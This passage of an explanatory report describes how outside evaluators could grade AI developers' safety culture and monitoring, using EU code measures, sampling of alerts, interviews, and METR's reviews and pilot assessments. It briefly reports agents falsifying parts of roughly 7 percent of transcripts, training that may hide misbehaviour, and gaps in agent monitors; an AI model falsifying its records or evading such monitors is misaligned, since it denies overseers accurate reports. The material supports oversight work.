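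The second step is to describe **the failure that the standard guards against** in enough detail that someone could recognise it. For Measure 8.3, an engineer might learn that a safeguard does not work, and either keep quiet for fear of delaying a release or tell a manager who has a reason to ignore her. The company would then release the model with the faulty safeguard. Evaluators can then look for specific things, including staff who are afraid to delay a release, managers who have a reason to ignore warnings, and warnings that received no response.

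Third, they choose **indicators for and against**. The code gives seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture. The table's first column paraphrases them, and the other two show how evaluators might use them.

| Example in the code | Question for the evaluators | Evidence against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework to staff | Can staff explain what the framework requires in their own jobs? | Staff remember an announcement but not its content |
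| People can challenge decisions about risk | Who last challenged a decision, and what happened next? | Nobody can name a case |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Who decides the pay of staff who assess the models? | Their bonuses depend on the release date |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | How did the teams closest to the risk answer? | One such team is afraid to speak, despite a good company average |
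| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | What happened to each of the last ten reports? | Managers closed reports without a decision |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Can a recent recruit find the policy and explain it? | The company sent the email, but few people know what the policy covers |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities or go public | How did the careers of people who spoke out develop? | Dismissals or poor reviews followed soon after |

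Some of these are much easier to stage than others. A company can satisfy the sixth with one email a year, much as a nursing home can fill its activities room for an inspection. The fourth and fifth are harder to stage because they depend on what staff believe and what managers have done, so they deserve more weight. The code presents the list only as examples, so a company could meet the measure without an anonymous survey, or fail it despite satisfying all seven.

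Evaluators should also decide before the visit how to interpret ambiguous facts. If nobody has used the reporting channel for a year, staff may have had nothing to report, or they may not trust the channel. The evaluators could agree to treat an unused channel as neutral unless they find a problem that someone knew about and did not report. Without a rule agreed in advance, evaluators who have come to like the company may choose the kinder explanation without realizing it.

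Fourth, they describe **strong and weak practice** in terms of events. At a weak developer, the policy is on the internal website, but most researchers cannot say where to take a concern, and the last person to raise one never got an answer. At a strong developer, a junior researcher's objection has delayed a release. The record shows who considered it and why they eventually agreed or disagreed, and she still works on the same problems. A developer could overrule her and still count as strong, since the measure requires a reasoned approach, not that managers accept every objection.

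The fifth step is to allow for **the developer's size and its models**. The code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways. It requires oversight of systemic risk, which a large developer can assign to a board committee and a small one to a single board member. Similarly, a company of 30 may not need an elaborate reporting system if everyone can speak to the chief executive, although staff still need some way to report concerns about the chief executive. A survey of a six-person safety team would be hard to keep anonymous, so the evaluators would have to rely on other evidence.

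A company's size should affect how it is expected to meet a standard, but not the result it has to achieve. The code makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk, and a small company can train a dangerous model. If its model could help someone build a biological weapon, warnings have to reach the people who can stop its release, even if the company has few employees. A large company whose models are far less capable might need less scrutiny.

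Finally, the evaluators write down **the reason for their judgement**. For a hypothetical developer, they might write that staff knew how to report concerns, and that managers had answered eight of the nine reports made since January. The ninth concerned a gap in monitoring. The head of research, whose bonus depended on the release date, left it unanswered until after the release. The evaluators conclude that the developer encourages people to speak up, but has not protected decisions about risk from commercial pressure.

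The developer can now contest specific findings, for example by showing that the bonus did not depend on the date, or that somebody else had fixed the gap before the release. A second team could also see where it disagrees with the first. It might accept all the facts but think that one ignored warning on a matter this serious outweighs eight good answers.

Developers and officials may also settle some disputes about meaning in advance. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Its members are the companies the code covers, so they have an interest in lenient readings. But the nursing-home industry also helped negotiate the Australian standards, and the Braithwaites thought such dialogue made consistent ratings possible.

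### Two attempts to make safety frameworks gradable

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was an early proposal for grading developers' safety frameworks, made when only four companies had published one. The rubric has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete, and graders rate a framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard").

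One criterion is *credibility*, the likelihood that a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Graders ask whether a clear causal path leads from the company's measures to acceptable risk, whether empirical evidence supports that path, and whether relevant experts find it believable. Expert opinion counts for less than empirical evidence because experts may be biased. Another criterion is *robustness*, which covers what happens if the company has misjudged a risk or a safeguard fails. One of its four indicators is whether the framework has "adequate safety margins".

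The indicator was meant to make the criterion concrete, but it still contains the word "adequate". The Braithwaites saw the same problem in American nursing-home law, where officials would replace one vague concept with three others. The indicator still helps, because a grader now knows to look for margins, but two graders may disagree about how large a margin to expect. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders may score inconsistently and struggle to tell six grades apart.

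They suggest three ways to use the rubric. Outside researchers could fill it in as a survey. In a *Delphi study*, participants would also meet to discuss their grades and could then revise them, much as the Australian raters did. In an audit, which would come closest to a site visit, a third party would see confidential information and talk to key staff.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used much narrower questions. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they published a score with quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. A company that disputes its score can therefore see which sentence the assessors relied on.

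Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted, for every criterion, the best practice found among the 12 companies.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
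| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column helps evaluators set expectations. A demand that no developer has ever promised to meet may be impossible, but a developer can't easily say that about one a competitor has already promised to meet. The gap is widest for governance. Companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

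Like Stanford's transparency scores, these depend on what companies have written. A company might describe a risk officer's role in detail and ignore her advice. Stelling and colleagues also assessed whether commitments were present, without judging their quality. Evaluators on a site visit could start from the same criteria and ask whether each commitment has affected a decision. But in two weeks they could not pursue 65 criteria as thoroughly as researchers reading at their desks, and they might, like the American inspectors, tick criteria they had no time to check.

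### When the developer wrote the standard

Developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. If evaluators check only whether a developer followed its framework, the developer takes less risk by promising less. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can meet that commitment by discussing one briefly. A California law gives large developers another reason to promise less, because it allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks.

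Evaluators can deal with this by judging separately whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Under the EU code, signatories are already expected to assess both at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and to record any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. A visiting team could ask for that assessment and check it. One developer might closely follow a weak framework, while a more ambitious competitor falls short of a strong one. A combined grade would hide this difference, which readers need to know about.

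Revisions made before a visit are harder to handle. Suppose that in March a developer's framework requires it to suspend its agents if the monitor covers less than 95 percent of their sessions. In August, coverage falls to 80 percent, and the agents keep running. In September, the developer changes the text to require "adequate coverage", and the evaluators arrive in October. If they judge the developer by the current text, they may find that it did nothing wrong.

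The evaluators should judge what happened in August by the version in force in August. When they arrange the visit, they should also agree with the developer on which version to use for current practice, so that a later edit cannot change the test. They can then treat the September revision as evidence and ask who proposed it, what that person knew about the drop in coverage, and whether anyone objected. The company might have had a good reason to replace the 95 percent figure. The figure might have counted thousands of harmless sessions while the monitor missed the few dangerous ones.

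Outsiders usually can't tell which explanation is true. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that readers had no good way to tell sensible adaptation from backsliding when companies published no record of their reasons. The EU code requires signatories to keep a changelog with a version number, a date and an account of how and why the framework changed. They must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming an update. On a site visit, evaluators could also read drafts and messages from before the change to see whether the published reason was the one people gave at the time.

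Outside standards can weaken too. Several developers measure their risks relative to those of competitors, and the EU code defines "best practice" by what developers themselves accept as best. If every developer relaxed its monitoring in the same year, a company's monitoring could become much weaker and still match its competitors'. Evaluators would notice only if they considered the failure the standard is meant to prevent, and asked whether an engineer's warning about a broken safeguard would still stop a release.

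## Evidence from documents and records

Evaluators usually see documents first. INPO's teams spent two weeks studying a plant's data before they arrived, and a team grading an AI developer could do the same. A message written during an event has an advantage over an interview months later, because its author probably did not expect an evaluator to read it and had no time to forget what happened or revise their account. But the developer wrote nearly all of these documents, and it usually decides which ones to hand over.

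### What to ask for

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes four tiers of sources that an outsider could use to check whether a developer follows its own framework. *Structural* sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company intends to govern itself. *Procedural* sources, such as process documents and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into practice. *Operational* sources, such as staff messages, interviews and observed meetings, show what people do from day to day. *Technical* sources, such as system logs and test results, come from the models and the computers that run them.

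Structural sources take little effort to gather and are fairly safe to share, because a few senior people can supply them without opening any sensitive system. Homewood and colleagues offer a review of these sources alone as a "minimalist" option but warn that it gives limited assurance. A more ambitious review would add procedural sources and staff interviews, and a comprehensive one would use all four tiers. Evaluators who had only organisation charts and minutes could hardly grade a developer's monitoring.

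For the hypothetical developer that promised "appropriate" monitoring of its agents, a request might cover the following items.

| Request | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and safety framework | What the developer has promised, and who is responsible | Whether anyone acts on the promise |
| Risk reports | The developer's argument that its risks are acceptable | Evidence that it omitted or summarised badly |
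| Minutes of decisions | Who decided, when, and which objections they heard | Conversations outside the meeting |
| Incident logs | Which problems staff recognised, and what they did next | Problems that nobody noticed or wrote down |
| Training records | Which behaviour the developer rewarded in a model | What else the model learned |
| Monitoring records | Which sessions the monitor covered, and how long alerts waited | Dangerous actions that raised no alert |
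| Internal audits | Weaknesses the company already knew about | Areas the auditors did not examine |
| Questionnaires and signed statements | What the company is prepared to assert | Whether the assertion is true |

Some of these records are much more useful together. If internal auditors reported the same gap in January and again in July, the minutes from the months between should show whether managers discussed it. Incident logs are also more useful alongside training records, because a falling number of incidents could mean that the agents behave better or that training has made their bad behaviour harder to see. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents, including whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misbehaviour.

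A leak could do more damage when the material is more sensitive. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a cloud security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. A developer can reduce the risk by having evaluators read sensitive files in a supervised room and by logging which files they open.

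Staff who expect outsiders to read their messages may also move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by requesting messages sent before the developer announced the visit. If a busy safety channel went quiet the week of the announcement, they should ask where the discussion moved.

### Whether anyone follows the procedure

A written procedure shows that the procedure exists, but evaluators need records of its use to learn whether staff follow it. Homewood and colleagues give an example of turning a commitment into *controls*, specific measures that a reviewer can check. The commitment is to keep a model's safety case, the argument that it is safe enough to use, accurate after release. The controls include an escalation protocol for the on-call engineer and a quarterly review of possible threats. The reviewer tests a random selection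 of controls and marks each one as implemented or not.

A developer could get a "yes" for the protocol even if nobody had opened it. The quarterly review is a better control because it should have left four dated records in the past year. Even with those records, the meetings might have lasted ten minutes each and changed nothing, so the evaluators would also want to know what the participants read and whether they ever revised the safety case.

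To check whether staff dealt with the problems they recorded, an evaluator could pick one alert from the monitoring system and look for the ticket it should have created, the message to a manager, the decision and the change to the code. She should also take an incident she knows about from another source and check whether it appears in the log, because reading the log alone can't show whether staff left incidents out.

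In the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in a classifier (an automated filter used to catch dangerous requests or answers) for eleven months. The gap affected the company's rating of chemical and biological risk. An evaluator who read only the policy during those months could have confirmed that Anthropic was supposed to run the filter, but the filter's operating records would have been a much better place to look for the gap.

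An empty incident log may mean that a company had no incidents, or that its staff did not recognise or record them. METR counted "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources when it assessed four developers in early 2026. Such an absence supports a conclusion only if evidence would probably have turned up had there been anything to find. Evaluators should therefore ask how incidents get into the log, and whether people on duty at night or at weekends ever add any.

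### How many records to read

A large developer's monitor might raise 10,000 alerts a year, far too many for a visiting team to follow up, but the team can learn a good deal from a small random sample.

Suppose that staff failed to follow the procedure in a fraction *p* of cases. Call each failure a lapse. If the evaluators draw *n* records at random from a much larger number, the chance that they find no lapse is

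(1 − p)ⁿ

If a developer's lapse rate is 5 percent, the chance that a random sample of 59 records contains no lapses is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. A higher lapse rate would make a clean sample even less likely. If all 59 records are clean, the evaluators can therefore be 95 percent confident that the lapse rate is below 5 percent. With 58 records the chance is 0.051, which is above the 0.05 limit for 95 percent confidence, so 59 is the smallest sufficient sample.

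| To rule out a lapse rate of | Clean records needed | Lapses at that rate among 10,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

The required sample size is roughly three divided by the lapse rate. It hardly depends on the total number of records, so a sample of 59 would do as well for a million alerts as for 10,000.

If the team finds one lapse among the 59, it can rule out only lapse rates above about 8 percent. To rule out rates above 5 percent, it would need a sample of 93 with no more than that one lapse. It should decide on the larger sample before it starts, because the calculation no longer holds if it keeps drawing records until the result looks acceptable.

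A lapse rate "below 5 percent" could still mean hundreds of neglected alerts, possibly including a severe one. If 40 of the 10,000 alerts were severe, a random sample of 59 would have a 79 percent chance of missing all 40. Evaluators should therefore read every severe alert and a random sample of the rest. They should also check how the monitor classifies alerts, since a dangerous case labelled as routine might never be read.

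The arithmetic also assumes that evaluators recognise every lapse they look at. They may miss some, because a closed alert can look the same in the records whether or not anyone investigated it. If they spot only half, 59 clean records rule out only a lapse rate above 10 percent. Reading fewer records more carefully may then be a better use of a short visit.

### When the developer chooses the records

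The calculation fails if the developer picks the sample. Suppose staff neglected 2,000 of the 10,000 alerts. A random sample of 59 would include no neglected alerts about twice in a million attempts. But a developer that chose from the other 8,000 could produce 59 properly handled alerts every time, or even 590. The evaluators would learn that staff had sometimes followed the procedure, but not how often.

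The worst records could be missing even if the developer does not intend to deceive anybody. A helpful engineer may choose cases with complete files because they are easier to explain. A lawyer may hold back anything connected with a dispute, and an export tool may leave out alerts from an old system that had more problems than the new one.

Evaluators should ask for a complete list of the records, use random numbers to choose from it themselves, and watch someone retrieve the chosen records soon afterwards, so that nobody has time to complete an unfinished file. They also have to check that the list is complete. Gaps in the numbering are an obvious sign of missing entries. The team could also compare the number of agent sessions listed with the computing time the company paid for.

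Some records will be too sensitive to show even to evaluators, but leaving them out of the count would let the developer choose part of the sample. If the developer withholds three of the 59 sampled records, the evaluators cannot call those three clean. If they count them as lapses, the highest lapse rate they cannot rule out rises from 5 to about 13 percent. This may be unfair to a developer with a good reason for secrecy. A trusted third party could instead read the three files and report only whether staff followed the procedure.

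### What four developers gave METR

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is the broadest example so far of evaluators requesting information from several AI developers at once. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR its best internal models and their raw *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The companies also told METR how staff monitored the models and how fast progress was.

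METR had used written questions before, when it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" as part of its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR reported that the answers increased its confidence that its test results were not misleading. Evaluators can use a questionnaire to ask every company the same question, and a precise answer on the record is awkward to take back, but they cannot detect a false answer from the questionnaire alone.

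In the pilot, METR ran its own benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks to test what the agents could do, so that part of the assessment did not depend on the companies' word. It relied more on the companies for other matters. For example, METR reports that they said they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. This matters because monitoring a model's reasoning is of little use if training has made that reasoning look legible without making it truthful. A team with access to training records could check for such training itself.

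The companies also reported incidents to METR privately. Such reports are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent misbehaviour by its own agents. But they are a poor basis for comparing companies, because the one that watches its agents most closely will probably report the most incidents. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. Evaluators who wanted to grade them would have had to make comparisons, and would have needed to establish how each company looked for incidents before drawing conclusions from the number reported.

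METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could have left without METR disclosing it, as long as the company had not yet approved any of its information for publication.

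This silent exit creates the same problem as letting a developer choose its own records, except that whole companies can drop out. If the companies with the worst private reports had left, the published report would have made the industry look better than it was. All four companies stayed, but readers of such a report cannot tell whether a fifth took part and then withdrew.

### A survey of 16 people at Anthropic

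Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, an outside reviewer, first assessed one of these reports in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it read the draft both with and without redactions. For its second review in March 2026, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with answers to more than two dozen questions.

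METR's third review concerned the risk that a model could automate scientific research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic had concluded in February 2026 that this risk was very low for its model Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

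Most of Anthropic's tests of what models could do on their own had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could.

METR asked to see more than the result, and Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an account of later conversations with respondents, an internal review of the risk report and some results from monitoring whether research was speeding up. Over about seven weeks, METR discussed this material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and sent them a list of its disagreements.

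The least worrying answer employees could give was that replacement was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45 percent. METR also complained about the small number of respondents, but having more of them would not have made it possible to tell these two views apart.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Respondents read in the opening lines that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety framework, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that employees could judge such things accurately in any case, because its own trials with programmers had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work.

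Five of the 16 respondents had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked them what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not question the other 11 in the same way. Rechecking only the worrying answers can lower the estimate of risk but can hardly raise it. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

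One of the five never directly gave the reassuring answer. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. The public documents mentioned the five initial answers, but METR learned of the missing one only from its correspondence with Anthropic. Evaluators should ask for individual answers wherever a company's conclusion depends on a summary of them.

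METR had two objections to the argument itself. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences without explaining why AI research would be automated first, and it had considered only full automation. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. This matters to evaluators who grade a developer, because a company that reaches a correct conclusion by a weak method may use the same method on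 its next, more capable model and reach a wrong one.

METR produced two versions of the review. The updated one omits the miscounted answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR recommends the original, which covers the risk report as METR first received it. Evaluators could likewise grade the document the developer was relying on, then record separately how well the developer responded to criticism. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though it let METR say throughout that a review was under way.

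The problem with the tests remains. According to the blog post that described the classifier gap, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low in August, but with less confidence. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the company's new report but had not. METR later published reviews of two sections of the new report, in October and November.

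### Transcripts of AI agents

AI developers have transcripts, a kind of record that nuclear plants and nursing homes lack. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a *transcript* as the log of an agent's activity on a task. It contains the instructions, the model's comments and reasoning, each use of a software tool and what the tool returned. A transcript can preserve every step, while a supervisor's notes on a maintenance crew contain only what she noticed and chose to write down.

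AISI reads transcripts because a score may not show how an agent got its result. An agent that fails because a tool is broken gets the same score as one that lacks the skill, and an evaluator could tell which had happened only by reading the transcript. In one early study, AISI collected 6,390 samples from agents that were based on nine models and worked on 71 cybersecurity tasks.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face incident, shows how hard such records are to use at scale. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They could not read all of this themselves, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of AI model access, which OpenAI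 provided free.

Evaluators can check an AI reader by sampling its work. Suppose it marks 1,000 transcripts as harmless, and evaluators read 59 of these at random without finding anything it missed. They can then be 95 percent confident that it missed something in fewer than 50 of the 1,000. That may be enough to describe how agents usually behave, but not to rule out a single catastrophic act.

METR also randomly sampled 30 agent runs to estimate how far one agent's influence spread. Nine had received work that could be traced back to that agent. The best estimate is therefore 30 percent, but with so few runs the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent. The sample supports the claim that the agent had considerable influence, but it is too small to give a precise figure.

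OpenAI supplied the transcripts, so METR had to ask how the company had selected them. The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, the company invited them back. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and gave them a more comprehensive set, which still left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. If the investigators had accepted the first set, they would have had much less evidence and known less about what was missing.

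Automatic records can also be inaccurate. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, although every case it saw was small-scale. Evaluators should therefore compare transcripts with logs from systems the agents cannot change. If a developer keeps no such logs, evaluators should record that as a finding about its monitoring.

A reader who lacks the background can misunderstand even a complete and accurate transcript. METR's investigators repeatedly saw one label in the agents' messages and thought it referred to a stage in a large project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators of such incidents to be able to interview staff and run the models themselves, as well as read complete transcripts.

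## Evidence from interviews and observation on site

Someone at OpenAI who worked with the agents every day might have quickly told METR that the label it misread was a name. Evaluators also need interviews to learn about things nobody wrote down, such as a warning that an engineer considered sending but didn't. But people misremember and have careers to protect, so the reliability of their answers depends a good deal on whom the evaluators ask and how.

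### Whom to interview and what to ask

Evaluators should ask people at several levels about the same matter. At the hypothetical developer that promised "appropriate" monitoring of its agents, the head of safety can explain what the monitor is for and what it costs, but the engineer on call on Saturday night knows whether anybody answers the alerts. If the head of safety believes that staff open every alert within a day, and the engineer says nobody looks until Monday, the evaluators have learned about the delay and that the head of safety doesn't know about it.

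It matters a great deal who picks the interviewees. Suppose that three of the 40 people in a department know that a manager ignored a serious warning, and the evaluators interview 15 people at random. The chance that they miss all three is

(25 × 24 × 23) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.23

They therefore have a 77 percent chance of interviewing at least one person who knows. If each of the three people who know would mention the warning only half the time, the chance of hearing about it falls to 47 percent. If the developer chooses which 15 people they interview, the chance can be zero.

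Evaluators can usually do better than choosing interviewees at random, because they can work out where a problem would have surfaced. The on-call rota and the names on incident tickets are good places to start. Evaluators can also look for people who recently left the safety team, since they have less to lose by speaking openly. At the end of each interview, evaluators can ask who else they should talk to and who would disagree with what they have just heard.

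Evaluators should ask about specific recent events, which people remember more accurately. For example, they could ask, "When did someone last argue that a release should wait?" The answer should include a date, some names and an outcome, all of which evaluators can look for in the records. "Do you feel able to raise concerns?" is a poor question because "yes" is the easy answer and nobody can check it. Evaluators should also avoid hinting at the answer they expect. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 partly because its wording did this.

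Managers and company lawyers shouldn't sit in on these interviews. An engineer is unlikely to describe how her manager suppressed a report with him in the room. Evaluators should interview the manager separately, since he may have had a good reason that she never heard.

Leaving out a name often doesn't protect the person who spoke. If a report quotes "a member of the biology testing team" and the team has four members, their manager can probably guess who it was. Evaluators can leave out the quotation and publish the point only if records or several other people support it. They can also interview more people than they need, so that being on the schedule reveals little. They should explain at the start when they would break a confidence, for example if they learned of an immediate danger.

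Evaluators then check what they have heard in a way that suits the kind of claim. They can look for the record that an event should have left, and they can watch a routine. Fear of a particular manager may leave no trace, so they have to see whether other people describe it independently, counting two engineers who heard a story from the same colleague as one source.

### Following one release through the company

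Hospital accreditors use a technique called a *tracer*. A surveyor picks one patient, follows her route from admission through surgery to the ward, and questions the staff who treated her at each stage. The surveyor can then see how the departments work together, which would be hard to learn from interviewing each department head separately.

Evaluators could trace a model that an AI developer released a few months ago. They would start with the team that tested its dangerous abilities, then go to the people who built its safeguards, the committee that approved its release and the staff who monitored it for problems afterwards. They would ask each group what it received, what it did and what it passed on.

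Suppose the testers wrote that a filter had blocked 197 of 200 dangerous requests, but that they had tried it only in English. The committee that approved the release was told in a summary that the filter "performed well", and its members remember a green tick on a slide. Nobody lied, but the committee never learned that the filter might fail in Chinese. An evaluator who examined only the testers would have found careful work and missed that the committee didn't know about this limitation.

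A tracer covers a single case, and companies probably take more care over a flagship model than over a minor update, so evaluators should trace one of each. Perhaps they should also trace a safety warning from the engineer who raised it to whoever dealt with it. If they stay for months, they can follow a decision as it happens instead of relying on what people remember.

They can also attend the meetings where people make such decisions. The minutes might record that a committee "discussed risks" whether it spent two minutes or two hours on them. An observer can see whether anyone questions the testers and whether the chair accepts evasive answers. It helps to attend the same weekly meeting several times and to ask participants afterwards whether they had already settled the matter in private.

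Evaluators can watch staff use a safeguard to see whether it works. They might tell only one senior person beforehand, then have an agent open a decoy password file, which the monitor should catch. They then time how long staff take to open the alert, and check whether the engineer who opens it knows how to stop the agent and has the authority to do so. The evaluators should choose the forbidden action themselves, because a company that arranges its own demonstration will naturally pick something the monitor catches.

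Watching is slow, but it can reveal what questions miss, such as the medication errors that American nursing-home inspectors saw and Australian ones overlooked.

### Staged behaviour, and visits without notice

Managers who know the date of a visit can prepare for it. Some preparation does lasting good, since a developer that clears its backlog of alerts is safer afterwards. But a grade will mislead readers if it is based on behaviour that stops when the evaluators leave.

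A manager with an hour's notice can warn the staff and put an extra engineer on duty, and one with six weeks can also rewrite procedures and coach people on what to say. Even then, he would find it hard to alter last spring's logs without leaving traces, or to get 15 people to describe an argument that never took place in consistent detail. Coached staff tend to give similar general answers, which is another reason to ask about specific events.

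An unannounced visit gives the developer no time to prepare, but the people the evaluators most need may be on holiday, and the files may take days to retrieve. AI developers also guard their offices and systems closely (OpenAI has escorted even the researchers it invited), so a team that arrived without warning would probably spend its first day waiting to be let in.

A compromise is to announce the visit but not what the evaluators will observe. The developer would know that evaluators were coming in November, and the evaluators would choose each morning which meeting to attend and which alert to follow. Embedded evaluators can do this more easily than a team that comes for a week, because they already have passes and accounts. Staff would also find it much harder to keep up an act for four months than for five days.

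Evaluators can use automatic records to measure how much a visit changes behaviour. For example, the typical alert might have waited 31 hours for a response in the six weeks before the developer heard about the visit, two hours while the evaluators were there, and 26 hours in the six weeks after they left. The evaluators should base the grade on the periods before and after the visit. The two-hour figure is still useful because it suggests that the staff can respond quickly when management wants them to.

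One such comparison can't prove that the visit caused the change. The week of the visit might have been quiet, or a new tool might have broken soon afterwards. Coincidence becomes a less likely explanation if evaluators visit several times on randomly chosen dates. They also need access to the logs after they leave, and they should negotiate that access before they arrive.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

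From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of better ones, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had both interviews and internal measurements, so the investigation is a good test of how far evaluators can rely on what staff tell them.

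METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that comes to about 28 person-weeks. INPO's teams of 20 used to spend about 40 person-weeks on site at a nuclear plant, but they evaluated the whole plant, whereas METR covered a single subject.

Anthropic gave METR most of what it asked for. According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi, the material included test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and training efficiency, headcount, the amount of code that teams produced, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. Their agreed scope was wide but excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

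Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than these two about measuring the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have understood so much unfamiliar data without such help, but it also meant that the people METR was investigating shaped how it understood some of the evidence.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are comparatively easy to check. The estimate is based partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests of AI models.

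| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty of one way of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices lowered the estimate to as little as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because its models are less closely tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

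The visit gave METR evidence that outsiders lacked. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had already published because it included new models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. In thezvi's view, someone who looked only at the public models could still reasonably have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

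As thezvi notes, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. This makes the result somewhat more credible, since the team had no favourite theory to confirm. Its members still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence, although most settled on a figure of about two.

### Twelve times as productive, or twice as fast

Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, staff using the model Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain.

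METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, Infobae reports, and one person's productivity is a different thing from the speed of a whole company. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The company as a whole then works faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

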